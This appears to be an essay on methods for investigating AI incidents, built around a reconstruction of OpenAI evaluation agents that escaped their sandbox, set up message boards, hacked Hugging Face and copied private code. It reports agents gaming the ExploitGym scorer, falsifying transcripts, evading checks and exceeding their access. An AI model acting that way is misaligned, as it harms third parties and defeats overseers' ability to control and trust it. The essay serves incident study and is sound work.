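Investigators can use this evidence to look for three groups of causes. System factors are in place before the agent starts work, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, an excessive permission or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its inputs, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, choosing badly, or carrying out a choice badly. Ezell and colleagues place these errors closest to the incident but regard them as results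 of system and contextual factors. They also say that the term "cognitive error" does not imply a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had recognised them and complied anyway. The two failures might well need different remedies, and an investigator would need the logs and traces to choose between them.

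The Hugging Face incident has plausible contributing factors in all three groups. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around obstacles by unintended routes, which is a system factor. The tasks were a contextual factor. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, which may be a cognitive error.

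The framework has no separate group for staff decisions, although an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe includes both supervision and organisational influences. This is a serious omission for the Hugging Face incident, in which people at OpenAI saw warning signs and let the work continue. An investigator should add such a group and ask for on-call records, internal messages and interviews about those decisions. The investigator should collect the written records first, because people who know how an incident ended may remember their earlier doubts as clearer than they were.

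Evidence can also disappear. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. Under a similar limit, OpenAI's transcripts from May would have been deleted before anyone knew in July that they mattered. Investigators should therefore start by asking for routine deletion to be stopped.

### The chain from May to July

By OpenAI's account, the chain began with tasks that agents could not complete. On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to get out through a shared server that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On May 12 another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, used the server to post a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began adding their own,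 and the server became a message board. (OpenAI dates the first known file from an agent to April 20, so the behaviour may be older than this explanation for it.)

By May 26 agents were using the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. On June 26 agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server, and heavy traffic from agents made it unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. Later that day they set up new message boards. About 1,200 agents had used the largest board by July 13, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied private code.

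The order of events does not prove that the failures in May contributed to the intrusion in July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the rebuild had erased the old messages, so the July agents could not have read them on the new server. OpenAI points to training as the link instead. The model behind most of the intrusion was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. The more serious forms rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. If this is right, the events in May helped cause the intrusion as well as warning of it. But OpenAI is the only source for that link, because training was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

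OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from a few sentences in the company's report.

| Date | What staff knew or did | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access | Whom the team told, and why the activity continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The grounds for that advice, and who reviewed it |
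| July 5–7 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, then rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about; evaluations resumed | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI reports no alert that led it to the attack | Why the restarted runs did not get closer supervision |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data | Whether anyone at OpenAI suspected its own agents |

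The restart on July 7 is especially hard to understand. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, yet OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Either the information did not reach them or they did not grasp its importance, and the two problems call for different remedies. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but it gave similar agents the same kind of task and access to the same kind of server. None of this shows whether a different decision would have prevented the intrusion.

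OpenAI discovered its own part in the incident almost by accident. On July 19 an alert flagged agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. By OpenAI's account, this attack was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the same exchange from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

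Hugging Face also reported finding the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. This is strong evidence of who acted, because two companies with separate records found the same credentials, server and account. But the companies had been in touch on July 17, and OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had already found the server's name by then.

### Weighing the companies' accounts

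OpenAI had the fullest access to the evidence and the most to lose from what it showed. Historians often give more weight to statements that embarrass the person making them. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that a team had seen forbidden internet access in May, or that staff had let a run continue after the June alert, so both statements are probably true. Its claim that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour favours the company, so it needs outside support. Outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had retained them to assist its lawyers.

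The report is also uneven, because OpenAI times many of the agents' actions to the minute but gives almost no reasons for its employees' decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from staff. The missing staff reasoning is the greater loss for causal analysis, because Wijk and colleagues published some of the models' reasoning but nobody has published the staff's.

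Hugging Face is the better source for what happened on its own systems. While fighting the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and it matched these with its own platform logs. It could not see inside OpenAI, and it described the agents' motive as an inference. It also relied on an AI model, GLM-5.2, to decode most of the hidden data, after commercial models had refused to process material from a real attack.

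Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, draws only on public information and reports many previously unknown behaviours. It is a valuable check because OpenAI did not choose the data, but it can cover only what agents happened to leave in public.

### Investigators' access and independence

In late July, according to The Decoder, METR called for companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and for independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the most serious ones. Those researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledged that a full investigation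 could take weeks or months.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to answer seven agreed questions. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. That is a lot of evidence for an AI incident, but they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and they saw only one transcript from before the July 6 rebuild.

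The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what agents did between July 8 and 13, but little evidence about why OpenAI's agents were disposed to do it or why staff did not stop them. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident.

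Getting more data changed the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected for signs of the intrusion, and later 1,196 selected for contact with the message board. On their third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages was part of the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had thought it referred to a phase of a project. To test how complete the larger set was, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Investigators who depend on data someone else selected should try a similar check.

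Wijk and colleagues had more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to say explicitly that an agent's conduct was deceptive. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check, as would having people read a small random sample in full.

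Agents had also falsified some of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. When a step matters to the causal argument, investigators should therefore look for confirmation in a record that the agents could not write to.

METR took no payment for the work, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues say that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Still, readers should not take a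 lack of criticism on some point as a sign that OpenAI did well on it.

### Reasoning traces as testimony

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working out what to do. It is closer to a witness statement than to a recording of what caused the model's behaviour, because it is the model's own account and may leave out the real causes.

A model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, as Ezell and colleagues note, citing 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. So if a trace does not mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent.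 These were short questions, however, and a model may have to write down more of its working to complete a task that lasts for days.

Training also affects how candid a trace is. Ezell and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models wrote openly about cheating before they did it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, models could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether it trained the model on its traces. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid such training, which may be one reason its agents wrote so freely about deceiving the program that would score them. One agent's trace included speculation about whether its thoughts were logged.

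A candid reasoning trace can still be wrong about what happened. Many agents wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put great effort into getting around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. The belief may well have driven what they did, but their traces are not evidence that the check existed. The agent that started the main message board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how far its own first message had prompted them. The investigators could detect this mistake only by comparing the agent's trace with the order of messages on the board.

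The rest of a transcript is often firmer evidence than the reasoning, because it records what the agent had read before it acted. Wijk and colleagues used this record to study how agents came to set up personal mailboxes on the board. One agent created a mailbox on July 9. Another created one about five hours later, after writing that the main list had become too crowded, and the researchers judged this to be a separate invention. A later agent opened someone else's mailbox and then made its own, writing that it would use the new convention. This is much better evidence of copying, mainly because the agent had seen the other mailbox first, though its explanation also supports the conclusion.

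Investigators cannot determine from a reasoning trace alone how training shaped the agent that wrote it. An agent that writes that it is joining an attack to help its peers may be describing its plan accurately, but this doesn't explain why helping them outweighed the limits of its task. The explanation may lie in its training, which a model cannot reliably remember. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed one another's requests. Testing that would require the training records, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

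## Testing rival explanations against the evidence

The organisations that reconstructed the Hugging Face intrusion mostly agree about what the agents did, but they disagree about why. Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions to ExploitGym. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, the company pointed out that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. OpenAI largely agreed, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.

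An earlier statement by OpenAI fits both views. Crosley's *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* quotes the company as saying its models sought "secret information that could be used to cheat the evaluation". Crosley takes this to mean solutions, but scoring code would also be secret information.

The disagreement is easier to follow with some detail about ExploitGym. An agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out the formula behind the flags, so they could produce one without breaking into anything. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in another way. An agent in this position might want a genuine solution, or it might want to know how the check worked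 so that it could fool it. That gives two explanations:

- H1: the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get the benchmark's solutions.
- H2: the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the scorer accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

If H1 is right, keeping solutions out of reach would remove much of the motive, but if H2 is right, it would do little to prevent similar incidents.

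### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracers choose between explanations by asking how probable each piece of evidence would be if an explanation were true, and how probable if it were false. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts the possible answers into four tests. The table gives an illustrative pair of probabilities for each test. Its last two columns show how much the odds on the explanation change when the investigator finds the evidence, or looks for it and doesn't find it.

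| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if it is false | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence is about as likely under one explanation as under the other, so it hardly changes the odds. One example is OpenAI's finding that agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks no model had ever solved. Agents with hopeless tasks have a reason to cheat, whether by stealing a solution or by fooling the scorer, so the finding fits both explanations.

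An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable. If the agents were after solutions, as H1 holds, they should have tried to get benchmark files once they were inside Hugging Face. Had they ignored those files, H1 would have been seriously weakened. They did go after them, so H1 remains viable, but this supports it only a little because agents who were curious about the scorer might well have wanted the same files.

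A smoking gun is evidence that would be unlikely unless the explanation were true, but it is often missing even when the explanation is true. For H2, it might be an agent's note that it already had its flag, had no use for a solution, and was entering Hugging Face only to look for scoring code. Few agents would write anything so explicit, so the lack of such a note would count only slightly against H2.

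Van Evera's example of a doubly decisive test is a security camera that films the faces of bank robbers, because the footage incriminates the guilty suspects and clears the innocent ones. It is hard to think of an equivalent test for what several hundred agents were trying to do. Most of the evidence in AI incidents probably falls between a straw-in-the-wind test and a hoop test, so investigators usually need several pieces of it.

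Failing to find evidence counts against an explanation only if the search would have found that evidence had it existed. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all their transcripts for signs that agents had falsified records. The model flagged 96 transcripts but missed the falsification by the agent that had started the main message board. An investigator who relies on such a search should treat "not found" as weaker evidence than the last column of the table suggests.

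Researchers can also mistake a theory's fit with the evidence for a test the theory has passed. Lemieux and Abouzeid guard against this by grading their conclusions. At the lowest level, the record only matches the pattern a theory describes. At the next, the theory explains the events at least as well as its rivals. They claim causal support only where some evidence distinguishes the theory from those rivals. Much writing about AI incidents would stay at the lowest level, because almost any explanation of why an agent cheated fits the fact that it cheated.

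### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

The four tests don't tell an investigator how to combine a passed hoop with two straws in the wind that point the other way. Bayes' rule does. In its odds form, it is:

odds on H1 after the evidence = odds on H1 before × (probability of the evidence under H1 ÷ probability of the evidence under H2)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the evidence favours H1; if it is below 1, the evidence favours H2. If it is exactly 1, the evidence doesn't help choose between them, however striking it is. Evidence that is improbable under both explanations still favours the one that makes it less improbable.

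Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), recommend working with logarithms, on the decibel scale that engineers use for sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, 10 is 10 decibels, and 100 is 20 decibels. Evidence for H2 has a negative weight. The investigator can add the weights instead of multiplying ratios, which makes it easy to see which piece of evidence matters most. Fairfield and Charman also argue that people find it more natural to judge evidence as quiet or loud than to choose between ratios such as 40 and 60. To set a weight, they advise the investigator to imagine living in a world where one explanation is true, ask how surprising the evidence would be there, and then do the same for the rival.

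### What the agents were after

The following calculation applies the method to the Hugging Face dispute. All the probabilities are illustrative.

We start with a probability of 0.6 for H1 and 0.4 for H2. We give H1 the higher probability because stealing answers is the more familiar way to cheat. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the cheating it sees in training involves finding answers on public websites or in version history.

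The strongest evidence against H1 is that the agents could already produce correct answers. This would be surprising if they had broken into Hugging Face for solutions, so its probability under H1 is low, say 0.1. It is expected under H2, because an agent that already has an answer mainly needs to get it accepted. Its probability under H2 is therefore high, say 0.8, but not higher, because some agents may have hoped to tamper with the scoring without having a flag at all.

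However, the agents clearly did search for hosted solutions. OpenAI says they posted requests on July 8 for evaluation material in Hugging Face repositories, and they later downloaded private CyberGym files. This behavior has a probability of 0.9 under H1. Under H2 the probability is perhaps 0.5, because records of earlier attempts at a task could also show how the scorer had treated those attempts.

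| Evidence | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Weight for H1 (decibels) | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | +1.8 | 0.60 |
| Agents could already produce the answers | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 0.16 |
| Agents searched for hosted solutions | 0.9 | 0.5 | +2.6 | 0.25 |

H1 ends with a probability of about 0.25, but this result depends heavily on the 0.1. If that figure is 0.4 instead, with everything else unchanged, H1 ends at 0.57 and becomes the more probable explanation. The two explanations are equally probable when the figure is about 0.30. The result depends less on the initial probability of H1. Even if that is 0.8, the other original figures leave H1 at 0.47.

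The dispute largely depends on whether an agent that could already produce its flag would still want a solution. There is a good argument that it would, because a flag is only proof of a break-in, and the agents thought the scorer would reject a flag that did not come from a real one. A working solution would have given them a legitimate route to a flag they already knew, which is why someone might prefer 0.4 to 0.1. On the other hand, many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an agent that believes there is no working solution has little reason to steal one.

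The evidence is also less tidy than it looks in the table. Wijk and colleagues say that the board had a general method for producing flags, and that one agent confirmed it by extracting a real flag and comparing it with the one the method produced. They do not say how many agents had used the method. Some avoided it and warned newcomers away, because they thought a flag appearing too early in a transcript would count against them. The evidence would be weaker if most of the attackers had deliberately not looked at their answers, though this avoidance also shows how much they worried about the scorer.

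More direct evidence comes from the agents' own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of July 11. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get at its code, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not check the classifications in detail. Still, they had the agents' transcripts, while Hugging Face inferred motives mostly from what the agents did. OpenAI had the transcripts too, but it mentioned finding solutions in a general discussion of cheating that also describes attempts to trick the evaluator. H2 therefore seems the better account of the main purpose, though not by a wide margin.

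Later findings slightly support the same explanation. DoNews' *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), a Chinese-language column, summarises a follow-up report that OpenAI published on November 10. Five agents had gained top-level access to parts of OpenAI's research systems during the July evaluations, and some of the agents involved read scoring code. This suggests that agents taking ExploitGym valued such code when they could reach it. But these agents were in a different system and may have had different reasons for acting there, so this is at most straw-in-the-wind evidence about Hugging Face.

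### Deriving the probabilities from a causal model

A figure like 0.1 is easier to defend if it follows from stated assumptions about how the causes work. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs show how to derive it in their teaching notes, *Causal models for qualitative and mixed methods inference*. The researcher draws the suspected causes as a diagram of arrows, lists every way each arrow might work in a single case, and assigns a probability to each combination of these ways, called a causal type. The researcher can then calculate the value of a clue by adding up the probabilities of the relevant causal types.

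Suppose a seemingly impossible task could cause an agent to join the message board only by making it search its environment for a way around the task. Suppose also that half of all agents would search only if their task seemed impossible, a quarter would search either way, and a quarter would never search. Likewise, suppose half would join only if they searched, a quarter would join either way, and a quarter would never join. For an agent that had a seemingly impossible task and did join, five combinations of these search and joining behaviors are possible.

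| Effect of the task on searching | Effect of searching on joining | Probability | Did the agent search? | Did the task cause it to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the difference | Makes the difference | 4/16 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the difference | None: joins anyway | 2/16 | Yes | No |
| None: searches anyway | Makes the difference | 2/16 | Yes | No |
| None: searches anyway | None: joins anyway | 1/16 | Yes | No |
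| None: never searches | None: joins anyway | 1/16 | No | No |

These add up to 10/16, so before anyone reads the transcript, the probability that the task caused the agent to join is 4/10. If the transcript shows that the agent searched, the last row drops out and the probability rises to 4/9 (0.44). If the agent did not search, the probability falls to zero. Evidence of searching is therefore a hoop test. Its probability is 1 if the task was the cause and 5/6 if it was not. Both figures follow from the assumptions about the links, so nobody had to guess them.

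The same exercise can show that a clue is worthless. In the simplest example Humphreys and Jacobs work through, there are eight equally likely types, and neither the middle step nor the outcome can happen without the step before it. If the cause and the outcome are both absent, there is a one-in-four chance that the outcome is absent because the cause is. Checking the middle step doesn't change this, because the model already implies that it will be absent too.

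The same clue can also support a causal claim under one theory and count against it under another. Humphreys and Jacobs ask whether high inequality caused Malawi to become a democracy in 1994, and suppose that a researcher discovers mass protests there. If inequality usually provokes protest and protest wins concessions, the discovery supports inequality as the cause. But if poverty makes it harder to organise and protest provokes repression, inequality would have helped democratisation by preventing protest, and the absence of protest would be the supporting evidence.

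Their calculations use three clues: a step between the cause and the outcome, another possible cause, and a consequence of the outcome. With only the arrows and no assumptions about the effects, the probability that the suspected cause was responsible stays at 0.25 whichever clues the researcher finds. With assumptions about direction and about how some of the factors go together, the probability starts at 0.200. It rises to 0.250 if the researcher finds the intermediate step alone, or to 0.212 with the consequence alone, and falls to 0.154 with the other cause alone. With all three, it is 0.224.

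These shifts are small and depend entirely on the assumptions. Humphreys and Jacobs suggest basing the assumptions on earlier research, formal theory or surveys of experts. They warn against inferring them from simple counts, because the number of cases with both inequality and protest does not show how often one causes the other. Investigators of AI systems may be better placed than political scientists, since they can sometimes run the same AI model many times to learn how often a causal link holds. Without such runs, a causal model makes the reasoning easier to check but does not show whether the assumptions are true.

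### Invented numbers and repeated evidence

These probabilities are open to the objection that they are invented, and Fairfield and Charman concede that researchers cannot specify them unambiguously. They value explicit analysis mainly because it locates disagreements and trains researchers' intuition. The Hugging Face example supports this view. H1's probability of 0.25 should not be taken as exact, but the calculation shows that the argument depends mostly on one judgement, which a purely verbal argument would also rely on but leave implicit. It also shows roughly how far that judgement would have to shift to change the result.

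This defence works only if investigators report a range of results. A single figure of 0.25 in an incident report would look like a measurement, and readers would probably quote it as one.

The investigator can also check some of the figures against data. The table gave the searches for solutions a probability of 0.5 under H2. In the classification by Wijk and colleagues, 97 of the 100 agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 must have shown both. That suggests a figure closer to 0.9. At 0.9, the searches are equally likely under either explanation, and H1 stays at 0.16. Raising the disputed 0.1 to 0.4 would then bring H1 to only 0.43. But after using these counts to set a probability, the investigator can't use them again as separate evidence for H2.

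Counting the same evidence twice is a common mistake, and it is harder to spot when the repetitions come from different organisations. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues all report that agents sought benchmark data on Hugging Face. If an investigator treated these reports as three separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the probability of H1 in the original calculation would rise from 0.25 to 0.52. The extra reports make it more certain that the searches happened, but they add nothing about the purpose of the searches.

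The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is:

probability of both under H1 = probability of the first under H1 × probability of the second, given H1 and the first

If a second piece of evidence is a copy of the first, its probability given the first is close to 1 under both explanations, so it doesn't help decide between them. Swarm traces uses evidence that its investigators found independently, by decoding more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads that agents had left behind a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face replied that these were duplicates of payloads it already knew about. Finding them independently is good evidence that both reconstructions are accurate, but most of the payloads record the same actions.

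Conclusions can depend on one another too. OpenAI says that the work of the METR and Redwood researchers informed its own analysis. If OpenAI and the researchers had agreed about the agents' purpose, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations.

In theory, the order in which an investigator considers the evidence makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. In practice, the order can affect people's judgment. Someone who has already read Hugging Face's conclusion may see every downloaded file as an attempt to steal answers. Investigators can guard against this by writing down the probabilities before looking for the evidence, or by asking a colleague who has not seen the result to estimate them.

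### Overlapping and missing explanations

The calculation above assumed that H1 and H2 could not both be true. In *Relationships Among Rivals* (2017), the political scientist Sherry Zaks argued that process tracers assume this too readily. Explanations can operate side by side or combine, so evidence for one need not count against the other. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021), she also disputed that Bayesian process tracing lets researchers engage fully with rival explanations, and concluded that the method as it stood introduced more bias than it removed.

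Andrew Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022) that researchers can always rewrite their explanations so that only one can be true. For the Hugging Face agents, the list could become "only solutions", "only the scorer" and "both". In an illustrative calculation, all three start with the same probability, and the first two keep their earlier figures for the evidence. Under "both", the agents' ability to produce answers has a probability of 0.6 and the searches for solutions 0.9. The final probabilities are then 0.52 for "both", 0.39 for "only the scorer" and 0.09 for "only solutions".

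The reply is mathematically correct, and the rewriting is an improvement in this case because at least 86 of the 100 classified agents had both interests. But "both" covers everything from an agent equally interested in the two to one that would glance at a solution if it happened to find one, and it is hard to say how probable any evidence would be under such a broad hypothesis. With five possible motives, there would be 31 combinations to consider. Zaks's objection therefore remains a fair warning about practice, since investigators who set up two rival explanations may spend their effort deciding between them when it would be more useful to ask how the two explanations combine.

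Speaking of "the agents' purpose" is also a problem because the hundreds of agents that took part did not share a single purpose. The search for Hugging Face credentials began with one agent's interest in a restricted dataset that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym. Two days later, hundreds of agents joined an attack that was already under way. The attack may have started for one reason and grown for another, so each reason needs its own test.

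The true explanation may also be missing from the list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations the investigator has thought of, so the total is 1 even if all of them are wrong. When Hugging Face first tried to identify its attacker, it listed two possibilities, and neither was right. More evidence would have made one wrong answer look better than the other.

Several explanations besides H1 and H2 could account for the agents' purpose. Of the 100 classified agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target software in its own evaluation, which would let it swap in an easier target. Wijk and colleagues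 also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

This suggests a third explanation, in which most agents joined because others were doing it and they might find something useful. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files. H1 and H2 don't explain such a sudden rise well by themselves, since the agents' need for solutions or scoring code had not changed that morning. But the attack had become easier, which would also encourage agents with a definite purpose.

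Bayesian process tracers accept that their conclusions hold only relative to the explanations they have considered. When someone proposes a new one, the researcher has to reassess all the old evidence against it. Adding an entry for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how probable the evidence would be under an unspecified explanation. Evidence that would be surprising under every explanation on the list may mean that the right one is missing. The investigator should also ask people with different backgrounds to suggest explanations before the calculation begins, since an engineer, a model trainer and a manager are likely to suspect different things.

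### Showing that one step caused the next

An investigator could establish that the agents wanted to understand the scorer and that they attacked Hugging Face without establishing that the first caused the second. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, argues that standard accounts of process tracing don't resolve this problem. Evidence from within a case can show that each step in a mechanism took place. But saying that one step caused the next usually implies that the second would not have happened without the first, and it is unclear what evidence of that could exist within the case.

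Wang builds on an objection that the philosopher Rosa Runhardt raised in 2015. Runhardt's example was Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War, which traced a path from the arrival of foreign insurgents, through the schools and training camps they set up, to radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Bakke had evidence that the camps existed but, in Runhardt's view, had not shown that the tactics would have been less common without them. Runhardt proposes comparing the case with similar conflicts that had no foreign insurgents, and specifying exactly what counts as similar. This requires evidence from outside the case, which is a serious drawback if the researcher chose to study a single case because no close match exists.

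Wang offers a partial solution that stays within the case. Different causes may produce the same general type of outcome, but the outcomes usually differ in detail. A researcher can therefore check whether the outcome has the features it should have if a particular cause produced it. This requires background assumptions about what each cause tends to produce. Wang presents this as one way to test a causal link.

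The message board shows both the appeal of the idea and its dependence on assumptions. Agents consistently began their messages with the letters "zz". This would suggest copying if an agent that came up with the idea of leaving messages by itself had no obvious reason to use that prefix. But the agents' standard tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put a message at the top, and another agent with the same tool might have chosen it independently. Wijk and colleagues think that the board's founder may have got the idea from a repository named "zzhacked". If so, the prefix was partly an accident, and independent invention is again less likely.

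The same approach can help identify an agent's purpose. An agent that attacks for a reason of its own should lose interest once the attack can no longer serve that purpose, whereas an agent that is following the others should continue for as long as they do. The coordinator that hoped to find its evaluation targets through Hugging Face had assigned other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if that hope had been its reason for attacking. However, its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

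## Judging what would have prevented the incident

Recommendations depend on counterfactuals. Anyone who says that a laboratory should have closed a network connection implies that closing it would have kept the agent inside. Nobody can rerun the incident to check, so an investigator has to argue the point from evidence about the case.

### The "but for" test and where it fails

Under the "but for" test, something was a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. According to the philosopher David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), closing the connection would have kept the agent inside if the agent stays inside in the possible worlds where the connection was closed but which otherwise most resemble the actual world. Lewis later argued that these worlds match the actual one until shortly before the change and then mostly follow the same natural laws. For an investigator, this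 means imagining one late change and working forward from it. Someone who imagines the connection closed should not also imagine a more careful engineering team, even though careful teams close more connections.

The test gives odd results when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose agents A and B each send a command to delete the same database at the same instant, and either command is enough. The database would still have been deleted if either command had been missing, so the test implies that neither caused the loss. Or suppose that A deletes the database, but B would have deleted it a minute later if A hadn't. The test implies that A did not cause the loss, although A plainly did.

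Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). The investigator writes equations for how each variable in the case depends on the others, and may then hold some variables fixed while changing the suspected cause. In the second example, B never deleted anything. If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's command, the database survives, so A's command was a cause. In the first example, we may suppose that B sent no command, and the outcome then depends on A's. The same reasoning applies to B's command, so both were causes. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets the investigator hold variables only at their actual values. Under that version, the two commands in the first example are jointly a cause, and each is part of it.

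The answer still depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the equations for the second example have no variable for whether B acted, they treat A and B alike, even though only A deleted anything.

The simple test still gives the right answer for someone who wants to prevent the loss, because stopping A alone would not have saved the database in either example. An investigator therefore has to work out both what caused an incident and what changes would have prevented it, since the two lists can differ.

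### Four checks on a counterfactual

It is easy to invent a counterfactual that supports a favoured remedy. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for better ones in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and Jack Levy refined such standards for case studies in *Counterfactuals and Case Studies* (2008). Four checks are especially useful for incidents:

- The imagined change should be clear and small. "If the archduke's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo" is a better starting point than "if Europe had been less tense in 1914".
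- The change should fit the rest of the record. If it could only have come about through other changes, the investigator has to include those too.
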